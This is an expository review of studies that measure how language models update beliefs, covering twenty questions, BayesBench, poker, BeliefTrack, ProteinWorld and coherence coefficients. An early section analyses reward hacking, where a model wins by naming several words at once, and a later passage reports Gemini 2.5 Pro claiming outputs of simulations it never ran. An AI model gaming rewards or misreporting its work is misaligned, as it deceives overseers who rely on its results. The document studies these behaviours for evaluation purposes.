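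Auzina and colleagues' later training recipe shows how fine-tuning on questions could change a model's beliefs. They took 562 games that Gemini 2.0 Flash had won, split them into 8,918 separate turns, and trained the small models to produce the question at each turn. The last question of a won game mentions the secret word, so roughly one example in 16 trains the model to give the right word a high probability after a full set of clues. This is very close to what the readout measures. Such training could teach a model to combine the clues better, but it could also just make the model more likely to name a word late in the game. Counterfactual answers are a good way to distinguish these two effects.

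### Detecting reward hacking

The 2025 study also found that belief measurements could detect reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the task in the intended way, in models trained by reinforcement learning. The abstract doesn't identify the hack, but the rules of the later game suggest how detection could work.

If a model works out the secret from the answers, the probability it assigns to the secret should rise before it asks the winning question. If that probability has barely changed when the model wins, the model probably won some other way. The answerer may have replied "Finished" to a wrong guess, or the model may have listed several words in one question. A question that names three words, each with a probability of 0.05, wins 15% of the time.

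Whether such lists are hacking depends on what the designers intended. Auzina and colleagues knowingly allow them in twenty questions and describe naming a category with its best-known members as the optimal policy for their environment. But in their game about cities, an automated check is meant to stop the model from proposing several cities at once.

Earlier researchers looked for reward hacking by reading transcripts. *ArCHer* includes sample games for this purpose. It reports that won games of twenty questions were mostly natural and strategic, while some lost games contained meaningless repetition. In a city game, it attributes some of the repetition to the answerer's errors. Reading transcripts works well for catching behaviour that looks strange, but it can miss a hack that looks like ordinary play.

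A belief measurement is automatic, so it could screen thousands of wins. It would raise false alarms, since a model can win by luck or with a synonym whose probability the readout ignores. It also stops being an independent check once training rewards a rising belief.

### Beliefs measured on another model's games

A questioner can fail because it asks uninformative questions or because it learns too little from the answers. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls choosing questions "action selection" and learning from the answers "belief tracking". It finds that agents trained only on final outcomes often stop asking informative questions and struggle to absorb the information they already have. When a model chooses its own questions, either problem could produce a flat belief curve.

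Auzina and colleagues separated the two by having DeepSeek-V3.2 play the games. They gave the transcripts to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and measured the probability each assigned to the secret at every turn. The small models did not influence the questions, and both received the same evidence.

These curves rose over the game, and more steeply in games that DeepSeek won. The difference appeared after only a few turns. The researchers call the correlation with the outcome strong but don't give a coefficient. They take the rise as confirmation that the models integrate the evidence.

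The rise could also come from DeepSeek's questions, which reflect what it has already inferred. If it asks about apple varieties at turn 12, it has probably inferred that the secret is an apple, and a small model could raise its belief in "honeycrisp" from the questions alone. Changing the answers while keeping the questions would show how much of the rise depends on the answers.

A different problem with comparing won and lost games is that some words are much easier than others. If DeepSeek had the same 14.35% chance with every word, it would find about 71% of the words at least once in eight games. It found 47%, so its wins must be concentrated on the easier words. An easy word is often one that models readily name once they know the category, and a small model's probability for it would rise quickly too. The won games may therefore show a steeper rise partly because of which words they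 contain. Comparing won and lost games with the same secret word would remove this effect, and would take little extra work with several games per word.

I still expect some of the rise to be real updating, though the curves don't show how much, because a model that ignored every answer probably couldn't win games after fine-tuning.

 

### Choosing the best of eight questions

The second test measures whether the signal is useful for choosing among eight candidate questions at every turn. The researchers get the answer to each candidate, keep the question with the largest ΔBelief, and continue the game from there. Auzina and colleagues point out that this can't work in real use, because someone has to know the secret to choose the question.

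They ran the test on the two small models after fine-tuning and on Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. All three won significantly more games than they did with ordinary questioning. A signal unrelated to progress would not have helped, so the result is a good reason to try ΔBelief as a training reward.

The reason the success rate rose is less clear. One of the eight candidate questions may mention the secret by chance. The transcript would then contain the word along with the reply "Finished", so the word's measured probability would probably jump, and the procedure would select that question and win. The paper doesn't mention any rule that excludes such candidates. Suppose that a question has a 1% chance of mentioning the secret in each of the last five turns. Ordinary play would then win about 5% of games this way. With eight independent candidates per turn, that rises to 33%, even if the questions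 are no more informative. For comparison, the fine-tuned models normally won 10% and 13% of their games.

The choice of question also gives away information. A yes/no answer carries at most 0.69 nats, while a choice among eight questions by someone who knows the secret can carry up to ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the secret is an apple and the procedure keeps choosing questions about fruit, the questions stay relevant without the questioner having deduced anything. A useful control would choose a candidate question that mentions the secret if there is one, and otherwise choose at random. The improvement over that control would measure ΔBelief's contribution more fairly.

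### How both studies could be right

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two papers is fine-tuning. Auzina and colleagues specify that the small models in the best-of-8 test were fine-tuned, but they call the models in the belief curves only "Qwen3". If those models were also fine-tuned, the two papers' results are consistent, since the 2025 study found that fine-tuning taught the models to update. Fine-tuning also made a large difference to play. Before it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model won none of its test games and the 4-billion-parameter model won 5%.

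The papers may also have used different standards. Suppose each answer raises an ideal reasoner's log probability for the secret by 0.5 nats, but raises a model's by only 0.1. After 15 turns, the model's probability for the secret has grown by a factor of 4.5, and the ideal reasoner's by a factor of 1,800. A researcher could fairly report either that the model's belief rises steadily or that the model struggles to update.

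Other differences could also matter. The 2025 abstract doesn't give the elicitation prompt, the source of the controlled questions, or whether the models reasoned before the measurement. A curve averaged over many games could also rise even if the model's beliefs drifted away from the true state in a sizeable minority of them. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose beliefs drift in this way, after which their actions become uninformative or repetitive.

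Fine-tuning and the choice of standard seem the most likely explanations. Running the original and fine-tuned models on the same DeepSeek transcripts would answer most of the question.

### Why a useful signal need not be calibrated

A model could pass both of Auzina and colleagues' tests while updating too weakly or far too strongly. When a question splits the candidates evenly and the answerer is wrong 5% of the time, an ideal reasoner is 95% sure after one answer which half contains the secret, which is odds of 19 to 1. A model that counts every answer three times would have odds of 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1, so it would be 99.99% sure and still wrong one time in 20.

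This model's belief in the secret rises by 0.69 nats after a correct answer and falls by 8.14 nats after a wrong one, for an average rise of 0.25 nats. The belief therefore increases over time, as in the first test. The increase is largest in games without wrong answers, which are also the easiest to win, so it correlates with success. If all words start out equally likely, the model ranks any eight ordinary questions in the same order as the ideal reasoner, so it would choose the same question in the second test.

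The outside measures of information gain in *GuessingGame* predicted faster solutions, even though one of them uses a language model's relevance scores as a stand-in for log-likelihoods. Informative answers help a player win, and many rough measures can detect them.

Another limitation is that both twenty questions studies track only the probability a model gives the true word. Checking calibration in the usual sense requires the probabilities of wrong words too, because a researcher would collect all the words to which a model gives, say, a 30% probability and count how many are the secret word. These data also can't distinguish a model that is confident in a wrong word from one that has no idea, since both give the true word a low probability.

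Researchers could learn more from the height of the curves than from their direction. In the example, the log-probability that the ideal reasoner assigns to the secret rises by 0.49 nats on average, about twice as much as for the model that triple-counts. The average log-probability of the truth is called the logarithmic score, and in the long run no other beliefs score higher than the correct posterior. Updating too much or too little lowers the score. But researchers can't use it to test calibration in open twenty questions because they don't know the ideal score, which depends on which words the model considers possible and how often it should expect the answerer to be wrong.

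## Comparing belief updates with an exact Bayesian answer

Open twenty questions has no known ideal for comparison, so several groups have built tasks in which a short program can compute the exact posterior after every turn.

### Tasks with a computable posterior

A task with an exact Bayesian answer needs a defined set of possible hidden states, a prior over them, and a likelihood for every observation under every state. If each observation depends only on the hidden state, a program can apply Bayes' rule one turn at a time. Psychologists have long given people such tasks. In 1966, Phillips and Edwards showed people poker chips from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and asked after each chip how likely it was that the chips came from each bag. Samanta and colleagues modelled BayesBench on this design.

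The posterior is exact only relative to its prior. A prompt that mentions "a coin with an unknown bias" doesn't specify which biases are likely, and the usual assumption that all are equally likely is the experimenter's choice. Under that assumption, seven heads in ten flips give an estimate of 0.67 for the probability of heads. A reasoner who expects most coins to be nearly fair, as if it had already seen ten heads and ten tails, would estimate 0.57, which also follows Bayes' rule. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the two estimates are 0.70 and 0.67. Disagreement with the reference after a few flips may therefore come from a different prior, but disagreement after many flips is harder to explain that way.

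### Scoring one turn

*Total variation distance* compares two whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The *error of the mean* compares only the averages, such as the estimated bias of a coin. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, coded as 1 or 0, so it needs no reference posterior. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

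Suppose a model is given the results of flips of a coin with unknown bias and tends to update its beliefs too far. Under a uniform prior, the exact probability of heads on the next flip is the posterior mean of the bias, (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). Because there are only two outcomes, the total variation distance between the model's next-flip forecast and the exact one equals the absolute error in the model's estimate of that mean.

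| Flips so far | Exact | Model | Distance | Next flip | Brier, exact | Brier, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 | H | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| HH | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | T | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| HHT | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | H | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| HHTH | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 | H | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The overshooting model gets the better Brier score on two of the four turns, and loses overall because of a single tail. If the correct probability is p and the model says q, its expected Brier score is

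p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the randomness of the flip, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for a wrong belief, and it is small. Saying 0.95 instead of 0.75 adds 0.04 to the expected score. A Brier score therefore needs many episodes to reveal a fault that a comparison with the exact posterior shows on the first turn.

### Coin flips in BayesBench

Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned, open-weight models on BayesBench: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. BayesBench has four environments (coin flips, film recommendations, social disputes and medical triage), and the first two have exact posteriors. The researchers measured the models' beliefs with multiple-choice questions, rotating the order of the options.

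In the coin task, each model saw 100 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In single-turn delivery, every reading starts from a fresh prompt that lists all the flips so far. In multi-turn delivery, each flip arrives in its own message and the transcript shows the assistant replying "Noted." Both formats end with running totals of heads and tails, so the model doesn't need to count. (Whether a list of flips and a summary of them produce the same belief is a separate question.)

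The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models' estimates often moved too little, and large models' estimates frequently went towards 0 or 1 when the exact answer was still moderate. The curves for the three coins separated more clearly as models got larger.

Part of the small models' caution could come from the readout. With two options, rotation averages one reading in which A stands for heads and one in which A stands for tails. A model that always answered A would therefore average 0.5 on every turn, and a preference that tripled the odds of answering A would turn a belief of 0.90 into a reading of 0.86. The software also records 0.5 whenever A and B together receive less than 1% of the probability. The large models' overshooting may partly be the best-guess effect that Wagner and Abend describe, since the prompt tells them to predict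 the next flip and respond with only A or B.

How the flips were divided into messages made a large difference to the smallest models. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten, and 0.18 with all 100 in a single message. Answering 0.5 on every turn, regardless of the evidence, would give an average error of about 0.18 across the three coins. The model did worse than that with one flip per message and only slightly better with ten. The gap between formats was smaller in larger models, though their estimates still missed the exact answer.

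### Why an earlier coin study was more favourable

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. They measured the probabilities that open-weight models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters, gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word of a sentence about coin flips. With no flips in the prompt, every model gave heads the higher probability. Telling base models how often the coin landed heads hardly helped, and they generally still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially for coins that always land the same way.

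Showing the model example flips worked better than describing the coin. Just three flips in the prompt brought Llama 3.1 8B's predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 didn't make them match it. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the remaining error comes from bad priors.

To test the updating itself, they showed models 50 flips of a coin with bias 0.75, followed by 50 with bias 0.25. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' estimates well. The fit improved greatly with a forgetting factor γ, which shrinks the old counts before adding each new flip:

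heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads, + 0 if it is tails

The tails count works the same way, and the estimate is the heads count divided by the total. With γ = 1 nothing fades. With a smaller γ, the total count levels off at 1 / (1 − γ), however long the sequence, and the newest flip always makes up a share of 1 − γ. When the next flip arrives, the current belief is worth only γ / (1 − γ) new flips. This number is the belief's *evidence weight*. The fitted factors imply these values:

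| Model | γ | Share of newest flip | Evidence weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 69% | 0.4 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 53% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 2.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 9% | 10.2 |

After 50 flips, an exact reasoner who started with a uniform prior and assumed the coin would not change would have evidence worth 52 flips, counting the prior as two, and the next flip would make up 2% of the total. The coin did change, so some forgetting was sensible and the fitted factors alone don't prove an error. But a model that takes two thirds of its estimate from the latest flip is only very loosely Bayesian.

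Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the standard each used. Gupta and colleagues let each model have its own forgetting factor and attributed much of the remaining gap from the Bayesian answer to the model's prior. Samanta and colleagues compared every model with one fixed answer, without adjusting for forgetting or priors. The studies also used different prompt formats. Continuing a sentence that lists coin flips is close to what base models learn in training, while choosing a lettered option in a chat adds instructions, position bias and a tendency to pick the most likely answer.

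The studies shared only some models, and the earlier study's main tests included no counterparts to the larger models in BayesBench. When Gupta and colleagues tested size separately in the Pythia base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, they found no clear gain from size and often a larger error at 12 billion. Samanta and colleagues call the earlier agreement with Bayes' rule "highly circumstantial", which seems right given how much the format alone changed the error of Qwen 2.5 3B.

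### From a user's taste to the next rating

In the film task, the hidden state is one of four types of viewer, which the researchers derived from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The model sees 50 ratings from one user, one at a time. It estimates the user's type and predicts the rating of a film the user hasn't yet rated. Labels such as "Item 14" replace titles and genres, so knowledge of films doesn't help.

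The table gives the average total variation distance from the exact answer, multiplied by 100:

| Model | User type | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were better at inferring the hidden type but worse at predicting ratings. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring a hidden state and using it to make predictions. When they told a model which type it had judged most probable, its rating predictions improved in some cases, but modestly and unevenly.

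However, the reference has more information than the models, because the prompt describes each type only by its average rating for each film. Suppose one type always gives a film three stars, while another gives it one star half the time and five stars otherwise, so both average three. A five-star rating rules out the first type in the reference calculation, but a model that sees only the averages can't use it to tell the two types apart. The disadvantage is greater for predictions, because the prompt omits the target film's averages to stop the model from looking up the answer. Even a model that put all its probability on the user's actual type would have to guess how that type rates the film.

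Missing information explains why every model falls short, but overconfidence might explain why the larger ones do worse. Suppose the exact probabilities for one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 25%. A model that gives each rating 20% has a distance of 25 without having learned anything, while a model that puts everything on four stars, the likeliest rating, has a distance of 65. But the vague model has the larger error of the mean, at 0.65 stars compared with 0.35 for the confident one. So the low distance of Llama 3B may reflect vagueness more than skill, and a fair comparison would also report how spread out each model's predictions were.

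The distances for user type need a similar baseline. A model that assigns 25% to each type has a distance of 61 from a reference that assigns 86% to one type, and the smallest models have about the same distance. The transcript may also worsen some models' results, because the assistant's reply after each rating is the model's own latest guess at the type, so an early mistake stays in the transcript.

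### Evidence that arrives in a conversation

The other two BayesBench environments have no exact posterior. Samanta and colleagues instead test whether beliefs stay the same when only the presentation changes.

The social dispute test uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. In the passive version, the model reads the facts one at a time. In the active version, another language model plays the poster and the tested model replies as an adviser. Models were less likely to judge the poster at fault in the active version. This bias was strongest early, when the facts were mostly background, and larger models reduced it as stronger evidence arrived.

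By the end, the active version had raised the error when the poster was at fault and lowered it when the poster wasn't. These effects roughly cancelled for most models, and only Qwen 14B and 32B did clearly worse overall. An accuracy score over a balanced set of cases would therefore not have shown most of the bias. Some of the bias may come from the simulated poster, since a retelling can soften details that count against the teller.

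The poster's tone had little effect on the final verdict but changed the replies. With self-critical posters, models argued against justified self-blame in 6 to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for other posters. These replies stay in the transcript, so they may influence the next reading.

In the triage task, a simulated patient reports symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis. The best models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 0.80 by the middle of the conversation, but the error in judging urgency barely changed. Telling models which style they had inferred helped several medium and large models.

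With accurate patients, the models recognised emergencies reliably but also rated between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. Samanta and colleagues see this as another form of overshooting, but it could equally be caution, because sending someone to hospital unnecessarily is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly keeping them at home. Small models rated cases one level below "urgent" too high, while large models rated them too low, as routine, which fits overshooting better than caution.

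### Updates that ignore the strength of the evidence

A model's updates can have a reasonable average size and still be wrong nearly every time, if they don't grow and shrink with the evidence. Poker is a good test because a bet can reveal a lot about a player's hand or almost nothing. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what kind of hand its single opponent held. They compared the resulting 1,084 beliefs with two references, one computed from the cards alone and the other from both the cards and the opponent's actions.

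The model assigned a probability of 17% to the weakest class of hands, while the reference assigned 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size, regardless of the strength of the evidence. They also use the term "belief inertia" because the model's beliefs stayed closer to the card-only reference. The two descriptions are compatible, since large updates in unrelated directions can cancel out and leave a belief roughly where it began.

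The claim of inertia is based on a small difference of 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The reference that uses actions also depends on an assumption about how the opponent plays. The result for weak hands seems more reliable, because such hands are common in any deal.

### Staying, changing and ignoring noise

A simpler test leaves out probabilities. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the BeliefTrack benchmark, in which the model lists, after each turn, every hypothesis that fits the evidence. The hypotheses are rules about triples of numbers in one task and faults in an electrical circuit in the other.

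Take three candidate rules: the numbers ascend, their sum exceeds 10, or their range is at most 5. The triple (4, 5, 6) fits the hidden rule, which leaves all three candidates. So does (1, 7, 8), which eliminates the range rule. The triple (3, 8, 1) doesn't fit, and since its sum is 12, only "ascending" survives. The benchmark distinguishes three failures:

- **Failing to stay.** A further triple, (2, 5, 9), fits and adds nothing new, but the model's list is wrong.
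- **Failing to update.** A correction announces that (3, 8, 1) did fit after all. The model should drop "ascending" and bring back the sum rule, but doesn't.
- **Failing to ignore noise.** The model gives the right list, but gives a wrong one when the same evidence comes with an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority.

Qwen2.5 7B failed in 97 to 99% of cases on all three measures in both tasks. Qwen3.5 9B failed to stay in 47% of rule cases and 43% of circuit cases, failed to update in 60% and 63%, and failed to ignore noise in 84% and 95%. Appeals to authority hurt performance the most.

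These rates come from a strict standard. Xu and colleagues ran every case three times and counted a case as failed if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a rate of 47% would correspond to about 19% per run. The list must also match exactly, and any wrong list counts as a failure to stay or update. A model that had the wrong list from the start and never changed it would "fail to stay", so the measure mixes unstable beliefs with errors of logic. The noise measure separates these better because the model must first succeed without the noise.

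Instructions to keep track of the evidence helped unevenly and sometimes made things worse. Reinforcement learning worked much better. After training on other rules, Qwen2.5 7B's failures to stay fell from 99% to zero and its failures to update fell from 98% to 2%, so a model of this size can evidently do the task.

### The effect of reasoning and code

All the BayesBench readings come from a single pass through the network, so the model can't write out intermediate steps. Filbry and colleagues let models calculate first. In their ProteinWorld task, the model must identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to, using up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate the exact answer.

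They score beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums, over all the classes,

exact probability × ln(exact probability / model's probability)

This score penalizes a model for discarding a hypothesis too early. If the exact posterior probability of a class is 0.10 and the model gives it 0.001, that class alone adds 0.46 nats to the score. The total variation distance would be nearly the same whether the model gave the class 0.001 or 0.01.

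The researchers compare each model with two ideal reasoners. One receives the evidence that the model collected, which isolates the quality of the model's updates. The other also chooses its own experiments, which shows how much bad beliefs hurt results in practice. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models soon moved far from the exact posterior. By the end, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the reasoner that chose its own experiments did. Newer models often picked the most likely class correctly but gave it too much or too little probability, while older ones did no better than random guessing.

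With reasoning on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The twenty questions test instead used a reference derived from the model's own likelihoods, as does the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient of Imran and colleagues.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has likelihoods with no simple formula, so solving it requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code, it tended to use overly rough approximations or report the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell almost to zero. A model may therefore understand Bayes' rule even if it updates poorly in a single pass, though those updates do reflect the beliefs it has available when it answers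 immediately.

### When the model must judge the evidence itself

ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods. In real science, most of the difficulty is in judging how strongly a result supports a hypothesis, and no program can compute the correct posterior. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment with published data on drugs, gene function and human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a particular type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 related results and states a probability after each. The result of an experiment that the model never sees determines whether the hypothesis counts as true.

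The researchers also trained versions of Qwen3 30B on the task, called Ibis0. One writes its probability as text and was trained with a reward based on the Brier score. Another, the classifier, outputs a number directly. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one.

| Model | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 66% |
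| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.297 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 50% |
| Ibis0, stated probability | 0.193 | 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% |

Two strong commercial models, both reasoning at high effort, ranked hypotheses fairly well but scored worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, in large part because their probabilities were too low overall. This may be partly because exactly half of the hypotheses in the test are true. A model that expects most drugs to have no effect on most genes would start with low probabilities, which is reasonable in a laboratory but lowers its score on this test. Telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

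The Brier score depends on both this starting point and the quality of the updates, so Igoe and colleagues also measured the updates separately. Over 16 results, Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, by an average of 1.01 nats of log odds, compared with 0.32 for Claude Opus 5. But it also had the worst Brier score, because its updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

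The factor of eight is probably too high. The model stated each probability once, with some randomness in the wording, and this noise makes updates look larger without making them more informative. The classifier has no such noise, but its updates were still about 2.4 times the correct size, even though it had the best Brier score. The version of Ibis0 that states a probability without reasoning had a worse Brier score, but its updates were the closest to the correct size, at about 1.1 times.

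## Checking updates against the model's own likelihoods

A researcher can test a model's Bayesian coherence even when nobody can compute the correct posterior, as in Igoe and colleagues' science task. The researcher gets likelihoods from the model and checks whether its belief changes by the amount those likelihoods imply.

### From Bayes' rule to a correlation

Take two hypotheses, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence, x. In logarithms, the odds form of Bayes' rule can be rearranged to put the change in belief on one side:

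log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side, the log posterior odds minus the log prior odds, is the *observed update*. The right side, the log-likelihood ratio, is the *expected update*. Imran and colleagues measure both for many pairs of hypotheses and pieces of evidence, and call the correlation between the two updates the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

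The observed update also equals the ΔBelief of c₁ minus the ΔBelief of c₂. If a model becomes more likely to name things in general, both rise by the same amount and their difference doesn't change, so the coefficient avoids one of the main problems with raw ΔBelief.

In their example, the hypotheses are two favourite authors, Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. Each measurement uses a fresh prompt that opens with the same remark about discussing literature:

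- **Prior.** The prompt continues "My favourite author is", and the researcher reads the probability of each name.
- **Likelihood.** The prompt states that the favourite author is Austen and continues "I prefer reading". The researcher reads the probability of "social observers", then repeats this with Shakespeare.
- **Posterior.** The prompt states the preference for social observers and continues "My favourite author is". The researcher reads the probability of each name again.

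Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.02 for Austen and 0.04 for Shakespeare, so the odds are 1 to 2. If "social observers" is three times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the expected update is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and the odds should become 3 to 2. If the model instead gives posterior probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04, the odds are only 3 to 4. The observed update is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, which is in the right direction but too small.

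### Results by model size

GPT-4o generated the test material, which covers ten categories, each with at least five hypotheses, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. This gave 6,460 comparisons per model. Imran and colleagues tested base models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each family. "Slope" is the gradient of a line fitted to the observed updates against the expected ones, and it would be 1 if the updates followed Bayes' rule.

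| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.681 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.594 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Falcon 3 | 10 | 0.688 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.739 | 0.46 | 75% |
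| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.743 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The coefficient rose with size within every family, except that the largest GPT-2 model scored no higher than the second largest. Size isn't the only influence. Pythia with 12 billion parameters scored only slightly higher than Llama 3 with 1.2 billion.

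### Why a high coefficient allows updates that are too small

A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall in proportion, whatever the proportion is. Suppose a model always makes 38% of the update its own likelihoods require, which is the fitted slope of the smaller Llama:

| Expected update (nats) | −2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed update (nats) | −0.76 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 1.14 |

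The points lie exactly on a line, so the correlation coefficient is 1. But when the model starts at even odds and receives evidence worth 3 nats, it should move to 95% and only moves to 76%. A model that made three times the required update would also have a correlation of 1. The slope is therefore as important as the correlation, and every model Imran and colleagues tested has a slope well below 1.

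They say the reason is unclear, but one clue is that the slope is lower for evidence phrases to which the model assigns lower probability. Most of the phrases are far less probable than the authors' names. Some are as short as "subtle irony", while others run to dozens of words.

One plausible mechanism is that a long phrase's likelihood depends on things other than the hypothesis. After Shakespeare's name, a model may predict a different vocabulary or sentence style, and each word adds a little to the log-likelihood ratio. If half of the variance in the expected updates comes from such details of wording, and the model rightly ignores them and updates fully on the rest, the slope would be 0.50 and the coefficient 0.71. The larger Qwen's values are close to these, at 0.48 and 0.74.

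If all the scatter were of this kind and the model updated fully on the rest, the slope would equal the square of the coefficient. For the larger model in each family, the slope is between 74% and 93% of that square, so some under-updating would remain, but much less than the slopes alone suggest. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the scatter comes from the likelihoods and how much from the beliefs.

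### How much independent evidence there is

The 6,460 comparisons overlap heavily. Five authors make ten pairs, but the updates for four of those pairs determine the other six. For example, the update for Austen against Dickens equals the update for Austen against Shakespeare plus the update for Shakespeare against Dickens. The test also repeats the same phrases with each of the three histories, so it rests on roughly 200 distinct pieces of evidence.

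The larger Llama's coefficient of 0.739 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.75 with 6,460 independent comparisons, and about 0.67 to 0.80 with 200. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because every model was given the same phrases. The correlation with size also relies on data points that aren't fully independent, since models in one family share much of their design and training data.

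Even a good text predictor may fail this test. The author comes before the preference in the likelihood prompt and after it in the posterior prompt, and people may not write these two orderings equally often. Someone who starts with irony may well go on to name Austen, but someone who has just named Austen has little reason to add that they like irony. A model that reproduced this habit perfectly would violate Bayes' rule in the test. Choudhury and colleagues found a related inconsistency when they reversed the order of candidate and answer in the game of twenty questions.

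Simple word counts, however, are always coherent, so they pass this check. Suppose 100 texts name Austen as the favourite author and 200 name Shakespeare, and irony comes up in 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. Irony is then three times as common with Austen (30% against 10%). The odds of Austen over Shakespeare are 100:200 across all the texts and 30:20 among those with irony, which is also an increase by a factor of three.

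Imran and colleagues write on their conference poster that the results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine text by its statistics without understanding its meaning. But a table of co-occurrence counts would score 1, so a high coefficient is weak evidence against that view. They suggest that future work test models with untrained, random weights, which would at least show how high the coefficient gets without any learning.

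### The earlier null result

The trend with size contradicts an earlier finding in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts about pairs of future events. For two events A and B, the products P(A | B) × P(B) and P(B | A) × P(A) should be equal, because both give the probability that A and B happen together. The researchers took the square root of the absolute difference between the two products and counted anything above 0.2 as a strong violation.

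GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%. GPT-4 did much better on the simpler checks. For example, on the check that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 52.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 10.9%.

Imran and colleagues consider the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A", but reject it as an explanation because it should have worsened their own results too. They suspect the scoring instead. Fluri and colleagues measured the size of the gap between expected and observed updates, which can penalise a model for being confident. If one model's expected and observed updates are 4 and 3 nats and another's are 0.4 and 0.3, both make three quarters of the required update, but the first has a squared error 100 times as large. A model that spreads its probability evenly over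 every token has no error, because its likelihoods never imply an update and it never makes one.

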